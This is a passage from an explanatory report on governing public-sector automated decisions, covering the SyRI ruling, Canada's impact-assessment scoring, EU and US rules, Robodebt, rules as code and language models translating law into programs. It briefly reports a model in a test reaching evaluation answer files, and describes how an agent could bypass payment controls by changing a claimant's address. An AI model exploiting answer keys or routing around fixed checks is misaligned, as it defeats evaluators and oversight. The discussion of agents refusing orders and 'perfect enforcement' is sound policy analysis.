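| A closed list of permitted data | The list had 17 broad categories, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them |
| Each agency checked that its own data was necessary | Nobody independent examined the combined files before a project started |
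| A steering group advised the minister | Its advice was not binding, and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud |
| Analysts reviewed the model's matches | The way they made their final selection was secret |
| An impact assessment of the legislation | It predated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the government did not assess individual projects, though there had been only about five |
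| Supervision by the data protection authority | The supervision was general and came afterwards |

The SyRI ruling does not ban risk profiling. The judges distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases in which courts had accepted matching that used limited data and objective criteria. In the German ruling on police data analysis three years later, the court likewise required tighter limits where the law allowed broad data and methods. The SyRI ruling also does not rule out all secrecy. The court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" the lack of further legal safeguards to compensate. A government might therefore comply while keeping its model confidential if an independent body with real powers examines the model first, much as the American surveillance court reviews the agencies' procedures under Section 702.

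The judgment is less clear about how much a legislature would have to change. The court weighed all the weaknesses together, so it did not decide whether, for example, independent approval of each project would have been enough to make the law valid. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants, and the judgment is final. The judgment removed the legal effect of the provisions on SyRI but left in place the more general provision that lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud.

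### Canada's score

The Dutch government could have caught some of these problems by assessing each project. In Canada, the Treasury Board Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess each system before putting it into production. They must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a score, and publish the results.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even to software that only supports an official's decision. The directive also covers programs that follow rules written by people. A department therefore cannot avoid the assessment on the grounds that an official signs the decision letter or that the program contains no machine learning.

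The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the scoring. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, meaning measures that reduce the risk, worth up to 77. The risk points make up the raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, sets the impact level:

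- Level I: up to 25%, little or no impact
- Level II: 26% to 50%, moderate impact
- Level III: 51% to 75%, high impact
- Level IV: 76% or more, very high impact

For example, suppose that the invented benefits system from the first section, which flags 5,000 of 100,000 people, uses a machine-learning model, and that the agency withholds a flagged person's payment until an official has checked the claim.

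Some of the questions are easy to answer. Under the wording of the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), the agency would say that the system uses personal information, concerns social assistance and relies on patterns a model found in data. It would describe the system as partly automated because an official decides what to do about each flag.

Other answers depend on judgement. One question is what proportion of clients the system will apply to. The agency could answer 100% because the software scores everyone, or choose the lowest band because it flags only 5%. Another is how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone. An official who expects a delay of a few days might choose "moderate impact", while a claimant who could not pay the rent would probably choose "very high impact".

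The secretariat's guidance gives the maximum score for each group of questions but not the points for each answer, which the online form assigns. The right-hand column below is therefore only illustrative.

| Group of questions | Maximum points | Invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 7 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 55 | 31 |
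| Total | 169 | 95 |

If the agency earns 61 mitigation points, the score stays at 95, which is 56% of the maximum and places the system in Level III. If the agency earns 62 points, it passes the 80% mark and the tool deducts 15%, lowering the score to 80.75, or 48% of the maximum, which is Level II.

The difference matters because the level determines many of the department's duties. These are some of the main ones in the directive's 2023 text:

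| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expert review, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them |
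| Special approval | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A single mitigation point could release the agency from having a human make the final decision and from obtaining its most senior official's approval. The deduction reasonably rewards departments for reducing risk, and its 80% threshold is demanding. But some of the mitigation questions cover things the directive already requires at every level, such as consulting lawyers, monitoring results and giving people a way to challenge decisions, so a department can earn part of the deduction by meeting its existing obligations.

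The weights also mean that serious harm to the people affected is not enough by itself to trigger the stricter duties. The questions about the decision and its impact carry 60 points in total, so a system with the worst possible answer to every one of them would reach only 36%. It would stay in Level II unless it also scored about 25 points for its data, its algorithm or other features.

Another weakness is that a department that has not investigated a danger can score better than one that has found it. The secretariat tells departments that do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, which is cautious for questions about mitigation but not for questions about risk. A few questions, such as whether the training data is biased, reduce the problem by offering "unsure" as an answer and requiring an explanation.

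The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* warns that scores of this kind can create risks of their own when people make errors or misread them, which is a good reason to treat the level as a minimum. The questionnaire is useful even without the score because the department has to publish its answers. If the department answers that a system has little effect on economic interests, outsiders can dispute that claim, which nobody could do with SyRI.

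Departments must complete the questionnaire twice. At the design stage, many of the mitigation questions are about what the department will do, so the first score can rest partly on promises. Before launch, the department answers the same questions about what it has done and publishes this second version. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

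No score can establish legal authority, and a low one would not have made Australia's Robodebt scheme lawful. Only one of the many questions in the questionnaire is about whether the project needs new policy or legal authority, so a system with no lawful basis could still come out at Level I. The directive separately requires departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage. If the lawyers conclude that the department lacks the power, the project should stop, whatever the score.

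### The European and American rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a written assessment with no score. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI that evaluates whether people are eligible for public benefits. The body must describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
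- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm it could do them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The body then notifies the national regulator of the results, but does not need the regulator's approval. It also enters a summary in an EU database, where entries are public except those for police, migration and border systems.

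Article 27 covers fewer kinds of software than the Canadian directive. According to the preamble, the Act's definition of AI should not include systems that only carry out rules written by people. A program that stops payments to people whose savings exceed a limit would need an assessment in Canada but probably not under Article 27. SyRI might have fallen outside the Act if, as the Dutch government said, it was a simple decision tree.

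These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports that a simplification package agreed in May 2026 moved the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The Act as passed in 2024 also set a later deadline, 2 August 2030, for systems intended for public authorities that were on the market before the duties began. Older systems, which were often built with fewer checks, may therefore be the last to comply.

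In the meantime, European public bodies must follow the GDPR, which requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The SyRI case exposed a gap in this rule, which lets a government rely on an assessment it made while preparing the legislation. The Dutch government argued that it therefore did not need an assessment for each project. Given how intrusive SyRI was, the court did not accept this argument without a better explanation.

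In the United States, the federal rules come from Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It replaced a memorandum from the previous administration, and a later administration can replace it without asking Congress. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and it includes a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. Agencies had a year to meet these requirements.

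Much depends on the words "principal basis". If a model selects claims for investigation and an official later stops a payment, the agency could argue that the official's findings, not the model's flag, were the principal basis for stopping it. That argument is weaker if the agency withholds the money during the investigation, because the flag then has a significant effect of its own.

An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular system only after concluding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, even though a person in a pilot can lose a benefit as easily as anyone else.

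Some power to waive the rules makes sense, for instance when an agency urgently needs a tool after a disaster. But the official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants to use the system. Canada sends its highest-risk systems to a committee of ministers, which is more independent of the department but still part of the government.

### Whether assessments stop anything

Canadian departments complete and publish assessments. The World Privacy Forum mentions the veterans' department's assessment of a system that supports decisions on disability benefits. Another, in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a machine-learning model for Employment Insurance, which pays people who have lost their jobs. Under an earlier version of the questionnaire, the model needed no staff training or special approval.

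It is much harder to find out how many systems have escaped a required assessment. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of the 409 systems in Canada's AI register serve internal efficiency. Many of those probably need no assessment, so comparing the register with the published assessments would not show how many were missed.

The published assessments also cannot show how often the process stops a bad project. Departments have to release final results only before a system goes into production, so a department that abandons its plan after the first questionnaire does not have to publish anything. The Treasury Board could provide better evidence by reporting how many assessments departments began and how many of those projects they then changed or dropped. No score prohibits a system outright, since even Level IV leads only to stricter duties and a request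 for ministers' approval.

The government completed an assessment for the SyRI legislation, but this did not stop the system from going ahead. Privacy First says that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, gave up SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit, though as a claimant it has an interest in crediting the lawsuit. The court ended the remaining use of SyRI.

New York's experience suggests that a duty to publish can also have little effect. A city law in force since 2023 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and to post the results. Galdón-Clavell cites research by Wright and colleagues, who found that only 5% of the employers covered had posted an audit, and that 96% of the posted audits reported passing results. Most of these employers were private, and the audits differ from an assessment before use. Employers with bad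 results have an obvious reason not to post them, so the high pass rate is weak evidence about the tools in general.

### Buying a system from a supplier

A public body that buys software can assess it only as well as the supplier allows. In Barcelona, for example, the city's employment agency used a recruitment platform whose supplier did not give the agency or its auditors the matching logic. In the Canadian questionnaire, a trade-secret algorithm counts as a risk but does not prevent the purchase.

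One response is to ask suppliers to fill in a standard form. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies, mainly American state and local governments, has a form with 23 open questions about a product's purpose, data, testing and management. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Two researchers scored the answers on a three-point scale developed by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

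Suppliers were good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms received the top score on that point. They were much worse at providing the information an assessor needs. On training data, 22 forms received the lowest score. One supplier wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. When suppliers did give numbers, they often left out what they had tested the product on. A benefits office can make little use of a claim of 90% accuracy in internal testing if it does not know whether the test cases resembled its own claimants.

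Some suppliers answered the question about performance with business results, such as a 70 to 90% cut in the time needed to write reports. Those results could matter to a buyer, but they don't show whether the reports are accurate.

The sample is small and includes products such as chatbots and tools for processing permits, so the proportions may be different for software that scores benefit claimants. But the suppliers' explanations would apply there too. The coalition publishes many of the completed forms, and suppliers use them to advertise. Suppliers also fear that competitors could obtain detailed answers through freedom of information requests. Some suppliers do not have the information. Many build their products on another company's large language model, and that company does not tell them what data it used for training.

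The coalition checks mainly whether the forms are complete, not whether the answers are accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation with the supplier, and relying on independent audits, trials and testing to judge quality. They worked closely with the coalition, which may explain their sympathetic tone, but they still report unflattering findings about it. A completed form mostly records the supplier's own description of a system, so keeping one on file does not prove that a public body has assessed the system.

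A contract can secure more than a form, because it gives the public body rights that it can enforce. Canada's directive sets out what departments must obtain when they use proprietary software in an automated decision system:

- The supplier delivers every released version of the software, and the department keeps it safe.
- The government may access and test the software when an audit, investigation or court case requires it.
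- The government may authorise outsiders to carry out the review.
- The access comes with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

Departments need to keep every version of a program because a person may challenge a decision long after the supplier has updated the software. If the department has only the latest version, an auditor cannot rerun the case on the one that produced the result. Departments also need the right to bring in outsiders because many lack the expertise to test a complex model themselves. The safeguards against disclosure allow an auditor to examine a trade secret without publishing it, which addresses the suppliers' main objection.

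These terms give rights only to the government, so the person affected would still depend on an auditor or a court to use them. They also allow access for a specific audit or case, which may not cover routine testing. A careful buyer would therefore add a right to run its own tests at any time and a duty on the supplier to give warning before it changes the model. The buyer needs to settle this before signing, because the supplier has little reason to agree to new obligations once staff rely on the software and the old system has gone.

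Contract terms are least effective when the supplier has built on another company's model, because the supplier cannot hand over information about that model that it does not have. The public body can still test the finished product on its own past cases and compare the results for different groups. If the supplier will not allow this testing, the public body has no independent evidence that the system is accurate or fair, and should not use the system to make important decisions about people.

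## Turning legislation into program rules

A public body can have full legal authority to use a system and still run a program that applies the wrong rule. Someone has to translate the statute into instructions a computer can follow, and each step of the translation can change the law's effect.

The first step is to find the conditions that decide the result. For example, the Dutch government's planning portal tells people whether they must notify the authorities before they build a wind turbine. According to Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, the duty applies only if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor more than two metres across, is not part of a wind farm of three or more turbines, and is not in the North Sea. The program must give the right result for all 16 combinations of these four conditions.

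The programmer also has to establish what each term means. "Income" could mean money earned in a fortnight, money received in that fortnight, or a share of a yearly total, and each meaning can produce a different payment. The statute may define the term in a section far from the one that sets the payment.

Exceptions can also be far from the main rule. South Korea changed its size limits for small and medium-sized firms in 2015, but a transitional clause let firms that qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A program built only from the main text would have missed this clause. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) compared the results of a hand-written program with the status that listed companies had reported for themselves. Adding the clause to the program raised agreement for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%.

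Finally, the team runs the program on cases that tribunals, courts or experienced officials have already decided, and investigates every mismatch. Sometimes the error is in the old decision, not the program. The test cases should include complicated ones, such as those of people whose circumstances changed during the year, because a faulty rule often gives the right answer in simple cases.

### Robodebt

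Australia's Robodebt scheme used the wrong definition of income. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the Department of Human Services took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the period they covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims a benefit for the next 13, earning nothing. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

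| | Fortnights 1–13, in work | Fortnights 14–26, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Correct cut in benefit | No benefit to cut | A$0 |
| Cut in benefit after averaging | No benefit to cut | A$200 |

Averaging therefore produces a debt of A$200 × 13 = A$2,600 for someone who reported their income correctly and owes nothing.

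Averaging can also err in the person's favour. If the same worker had been on benefit all year, the correct cut would have been A$450 in each of the 13 working fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, but averaging gives A$5,200. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so tests on people with steady wages would have found nothing wrong.

When the figures differed, the department asked the person to explain and treated a failure to do so as proof of a debt, which put the burden of proof on them. Federal Court judge Beach (2026) said in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, which approved the latest settlement, that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people between 2015 and 2019, or roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from later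 benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that payments legally depended on actual fortnightly income and that averaging income might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a paper recording the department's view that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

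The Administrative Appeals Tribunal then repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. A careful department would have used those decisions as test cases. The government instead kept the scheme going until November 2019, when it agreed to Federal Court orders declaring that debts calculated this way were unlawful.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found that by the start of 2017 it was apparent that the scheme was unfair, probably illegal and cruel. It also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice seemed to have reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that he had relied on departmental advice. The Royal Commission found that another minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage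 criticism.

The first Robodebt class action settlement, in 2021, paid people about A$112 million on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. The documents supported a new claim that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government settled that claim before any court tried it. Attorney-General Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral" when announcing the agreement in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*.

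The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Most people from whom the government collected unlawful debts can take a fixed A$1,750. Those who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss. Claimants can instead seek an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Relatives and partners of a person who died can claim if a debt contributed to the death and the death made them mentally ill. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October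 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments are expected to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

### Rules as code and Catala

"Rules as code" is the practice of writing an executable version of a law, ideally while drafting the law itself. Drafters can then find gaps before Parliament votes, and agencies do not each have to write their own version. Researchers had turned the British Nationality Act into a program by 1986, before the practice had this name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces the current practice to New Zealand's Better Rules programme of 2018. Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since the same year. In Australia, coding the income test alongside the statute would have made it obvious that the program needed fortnightly figures, but it would not have stopped officials who already knew that and went ahead without them.

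The French public finance administration has coded parts of French tax law in Catala, a programming language designed for legislation. Statutes usually state a general rule and then add exceptions, sometimes many pages later. In most languages, a programmer has to combine these into one long chain of "if" and "else" and rearrange it whenever Parliament adds an exception. Catala is instead based on prioritised default logic, in which a general rule holds unless an exception overrides it (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021).

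A benefit might stop when savings exceed a limit, with an exception for compensation paid after an injury. In Catala, the programmer can write the limit as the default and the compensation rule as an exception to it, each matching its own section of the statute. The program checks the exceptions first. If one applies, its result replaces the default; otherwise, the default stands. If two exceptions of equal rank apply, the program reports a conflict. This is useful to a drafter because ordinary code would silently apply whichever exception the programmer put first.

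Catala's designers used the language to code French family benefits and complex sections of the US tax code. They also proved mathematically that their method of translating Catala into a simpler language preserves its meaning. The proof guards against errors in that translation, but a programmer could still misread the statute when writing the Catala code.

Comparing programs has exposed errors. Bae reports that the Catala version of French family benefits matched the government's official simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another system for coding tax and benefit law. Work on French housing benefits uncovered small choices of interpretation that programmers had made. A related project, Mlang, reproduced the French income tax calculation and passed all 476 usable tests that the tax administration's lawyers had written for 2018.

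Tax calculations are a favourable case because experts mostly agree on the answers. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act into rules. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. If a public body has only one person code a statute, it may never learn how many of that person's choices another expert would dispute.

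### Language models as translators

Translating law into code by hand is slow and expensive. Direct File, the US government's online tax filing system, took more than two years and $16 million to build, according to *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have therefore tested whether large language models can write the code.

Language models had weak results at turning legislation into program rules in 2025. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) tested models on translating tax rules and the facts of a case into a logic program without worked examples. Smaller models solved only a handful of cases, and all the larger ones solved at least 10%. OpenAI's o3 did better with this method than with any other in the study.

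Newer models do much better on tax forms. Han and colleagues gave models the official US forms and instructions and had them write a small function for each line. The researchers ran the resulting program on sample returns, had the model correct its mistakes, and then scored the finished program on separate returns that accountants wrote. The table shows the share of 2025 returns that the programs computed entirely correctly, using the better of two repair methods.

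| Model | Model works out the return itself, with web search | Program written in one pass | Program after testing and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | Not reported | 0% | 0% |

A public body is better off having the model write a program that people can test than having it decide each case. Repair does not always help. On the 2024 forms, GPT-6 scored 100% in one pass, but one repair method lowered this to 86.3%.

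Code written by people can also contain errors. The researchers compared 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 with the reference versions and proved 43 equivalent. Six of the other seven differed because of the model's errors. The seventh differed because of an error in the reference code, which gave some widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

Tax forms are also unusually easy to translate, because officials have already turned the statute into numbered steps. Graus had GPT-5.1 turn the text of Dutch planning law into programs and compared them with the government's own working programs. Even when GPT-5.1 was given the correct list of inputs and outputs, its programs matched the official result in only 51–53% of scenarios on average. One program about wind turbine noise had a structure close to the official version's but gave the same answer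 only 30% of the time. A lawyer reviewing a diagram of it could easily have approved it. GPT-5.1 is older than the models in the table, and Graus had switched off its step-by-step reasoning, so current models may do better.

A high score can also mislead if the answer key is wrong. In Bae's Korean test, programs written by Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with Bae's own program in 98.9% of cases but with the companies' reports in only 89.0%. Bae's program matched the reports only 89.1% of the time, so most of that gap did not come from the model's errors. Bae's program left out rules on ownership, and some companies may have misreported their status. A department that grades a model against its own reading of the law tests only for agreement with that reading, so if Australian officials had used averaging as the answer key, a program that averaged would have scored 100%.

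The model must also have no access to the answer key. In Bae's first round of tests, the model named the correct revenue limit every time without being given the law. Bae discarded that round after finding the names of evaluation files in the model's logs. Once Bae isolated the model from the files, it named the correct limit in 60% of the same cases, still without the law.

### Words that leave a choice

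Some legal terms are vague on purpose. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" as examples, and notes that such words leave room for context and changing social norms. Suppose a statute lets an official waive a penalty if a claimant had a reasonable excuse for missing an appointment. A programmer who codes this as "illness or bereavement" has created a narrower rule. A claimant whose bus broke down would then lose money under a rule that no legislature voted on and that few people outside the department may ever see.

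Even text that looks precise can force a choice between readings. When the Korean transitional clause expired in 2018, it was unclear whether firms that had relied on it could then claim a separate three-year grace period. Bae found no court decision or official guidance on this, but a program has to apply one reading or the other. The two readings led to different results in 189 company reports, and in 130 of them the companies' own statements supported the stricter reading. Those statements are useful evidence of how firms understood the clause, but they would not bind a court.

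Officials can also change how they apply a vague standard. German health insurers decide whether hospitals may perform certain procedures, partly by judging whether there are "justified substantial doubts" that a hospital will reach the required minimum number. Among hospital sites below that minimum, the share that still received permission rose from 34% to 64% over four years of decisions. A program that copied the insurers' early practice would have given the wrong result in many later cases.

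The usual solution is to have code compute the fixed part of a decision and send the rest to a person. For the missed appointment, the program could confirm that the department sent the notice and that the claimant did not attend, then leave an official to consider the excuse. *Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests that code can also check whether the official's reasoning addresses every factor the law requires. This check can catch an omission, but an official can mention every factor and still weigh them badly.

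This division of work is sound, but someone still has to write the rule that decides which cases reach a person. If the program refers a case only when the claimant sends in an excuse, people who never opened the letter get no human judgement. Cases with missing facts should go to a person too, as cases involving vague legal wording do. The Australian rule on fortnightly income was clear, but the department lacked the fortnightly figures and relied on an assumption instead. The program should have sent these cases to an official to obtain the figures.

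### Fixed checks around a model

A statistical or language model contains no coded version of the statute that a lawyer could read line by line. A public body can still surround the model with ordinary code that enforces fixed limits on:

- **inputs**, by passing on only the data that the law allows and blocking, for example, a claimant's nationality;
- **outputs**, by rejecting a payment above the legal maximum, or any answer other than "pay" or "refer to an official";
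- **actions**, by giving the model's account no permission to stop a payment, so that only an official can do it.

One such check prevents the system from recording a debt for any fortnight unless the file contains evidence of earnings in that fortnight. It would have blocked every Robodebt based on averaging alone, and it requires no understanding of how the rest of the system works.

The checks catch only the errors their rules cover, so they miss many. Britain's benefit advances model referred non-UK nationals too often even though it left out nationality. A payment limit catches impossible amounts but not plausible amounts that are wrong for the claimant. A language model's summary of an interview can pass every check on length and format but leave out the crucial fact.

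The checks should run in separate software that the model cannot alter, and they must cover every way of taking the action. For a decade, the FBI's controls did not apply to its search filter because the software did not treat using the filter as a query. A benefits system would have the same weakness if it blocked the model from stopping a payment directly but let it change the claimant's address. Letters would then go to the wrong place, and the payment would stop because the claimant had not replied.

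### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

Fixed checks cover only actions that someone foresaw, and an agent may take others. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build agents to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. It argues that developers no longer need to translate the law into code to do this, because the best models can already read and reason about ordinary legal text with some reliability. In difficult cases, an agent could consult a lawyer.

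They think the need is greatest in government. An official who receives an unlawful order may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent built only to do what its superiors want has neither reason to refuse. Suing the government afterwards is a weak deterrent, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) attributes to legal immunities and to damages being paid from public funds rather than by the senior officials responsible. Taxpayers are paying for the Robodebt settlement, for example. Some workshop participants thought liability could restrain private companies' agents, but few disputed that it would restrain government agents less than it restrains human officials.

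*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues against placing legal duties directly on AI agents. It argues that they are "fundamentally software", and that the law governing human agents is better used as a list of harms to prevent than applied directly to AI agents. Officials could also blame an AI agent for breaking a duty that was really theirs. But developers could build agents to refuse unlawful orders without making the agents legally responsible for anything.

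The workshop report acknowledges that developers do not yet know how to make agents reliably do what their principals intend, and the same difficulty applies to making them obey the law. So an agent's tendency to refuse cannot replace a fixed check on clearly forbidden actions.

Participants also discussed the danger of "perfect enforcement". Officials often overlook trivial breaches, and a legislature may have written a strict rule expecting them to. An agent that applied the rule every time could make it much harsher without anyone changing the text. The proposal mainly covers agents' own conduct, which limits this danger, but a benefits agent that acted on every late form as if required to would still pose it.

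The hardest cases are those in which the government itself disputes or conceals what the law requires. An agent that had read the 2014 legal advice might have refused to calculate debts by averaging, but it would have had much less reason to refuse if it had seen only the Cabinet proposal, which said that no new legislation was needed. If the department could also instruct the agent to accept the view of the department's lawyers, the agent would refuse only when the department already agreed that the order was unlawful. Sending disputed orders to a lawyer outside the department would reduce that risk, provided the lawyer also saw the earlier advice.

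## Recording each decision so that it can be checked later

The Royal Commission published internal documents showing what officials had known about Robodebt as a whole, but a person who disputes a single decision needs a record, made at the time, of how the agency reached that decision. Without one, a tribunal may be unable to find the mistake, and the agency cannot tell who else the mistake affected.

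Many systems log only that a particular program produced a particular result. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes repeating a decision, which requires the same inputs and program version, from judging it. An investigator judging a decision also needs to know whether the right data was available, whether the model suited the task and whether an official had grounds to override the decision.

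### What a record must hold

Small omissions can make a record useless. Solozobov gives the example of a payment that a fraud model scores at 0.72, just under the 0.75 at which staff would review it. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, an auditor can't tell from the score alone whether the model scored it too low or the threshold was too high. The record must therefore include the threshold that applied when the payment was scored.

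Take the invented agency that pays 100,000 people and flags 5,000 of them. Suppose that the law stops payments to anyone with savings above £10,000, and counts half of a joint account as the claimant's. A full record for one flagged person might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Claim 48213, scored on 3 March at 02:14 |
| Legal power | Section of the benefits statute that lets the agency withhold a payment during a check |
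| Inputs and their sources | Bank balance of £14,200 (bank's report of 1 March); no earnings (tax office file of 28 February); household of two (claim form of last June) |
| Data left out before scoring | Nationality, which the law forbids the agency to use; type of account, which the data-preparation program dropped |
| Versions | Data-preparation program 9, model 4.2, savings rules 17 |
| Score and threshold | 0.23, against a threshold of 0.10 that the head of fraud approved on 10 January |
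| Output | Flag, and a hold on the payment from 3 March |
| Material screened out | The search tool found nine documents and displayed five. The other four include the claimant's letter of 12 February about a joint account |
| What the official saw | The flag, the bank balance and the five documents, but not the score |
| What the official did | Officer 212 opened the case on 5 March at 10:06, read two documents and stopped the payment at 10:10 |
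| Final reason | Savings of £14,200 are above the limit of £10,000 |

The decision is wrong because the claimant shares the account with her sister, so only £7,100 counts and she is under the limit. A basic log would show a flag, a review and a stopped payment, as if the safeguards had worked. The full record shows that one program dropped the account type and another left her letter off the screen. The agency can then look for all other joint account holders whose data went through version 9.

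The agency also needs a shorter record for each of the 95,000 people it did not flag, with at least the inputs, versions and score. Without these records, auditors could not investigate why the system missed 1,000 overpayments, or compare how it scored different groups.

Random choices need a record too. Some agencies pick cases for review partly at random, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, warn that an official could rerun a random selection until it produced the preferred names. They propose calculating every random choice from a single starting number, called a seed, which the agency records. The seed should come from a source the official does not control, such as a public dice roll. An auditor can then repeat the selection exactly.

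### Material the official never saw

The letter in the example matters because the official made the final decision but did not choose what to read. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, compares software that ranks documents and drafts recommendations to the palace officials who carried reports to the emperor in Tang dynasty China. The officials gained power by deciding which reports reached him first, often without falsifying any. Niu argues that organisations should log what evidence the software showed and omitted, which options it offered, and what happened when a user disagreed.

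Niu also argues that efficient, digitised administrations can hide their failures. In a comparison of countries from 2016 to 2024, those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. This fits the theory, but capable governments may also make fewer mistakes. Logging omissions is useful whichever explanation is right, because a reviewer cannot notice a missing letter without some trace of it.

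A record can identify the files a system searched, the documents it found, the order in which it ranked them and the point at which it stopped displaying them, though it cannot list everything the system ignored. If a language model summarises an interview, the agency should keep the full transcript with the summary, so that a reviewer can look for what the summary left out. It should also keep the model's version and instructions. The record should include the options on the official's screen, because an official who could only choose "stop" or "release" had no way to ask the claimant a question first.

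### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act does not specify what a benefits system must record about each decision (European Commission, *Article 12*).

It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. Those logs must at least contain:

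- the start and end of each use
- the database the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

This minimum does not include the input data for people the system failed to match, so the log may not help much in studying missed matches. The gap is defensible because filling it would mean storing the face of everyone who walked past.

A body that uses a high-risk system must keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, places the same duty on the supplier. Because each must keep only the logs under its control, a public body that runs software on a supplier's servers should settle in the contract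 who keeps which logs and how the body can get copies.

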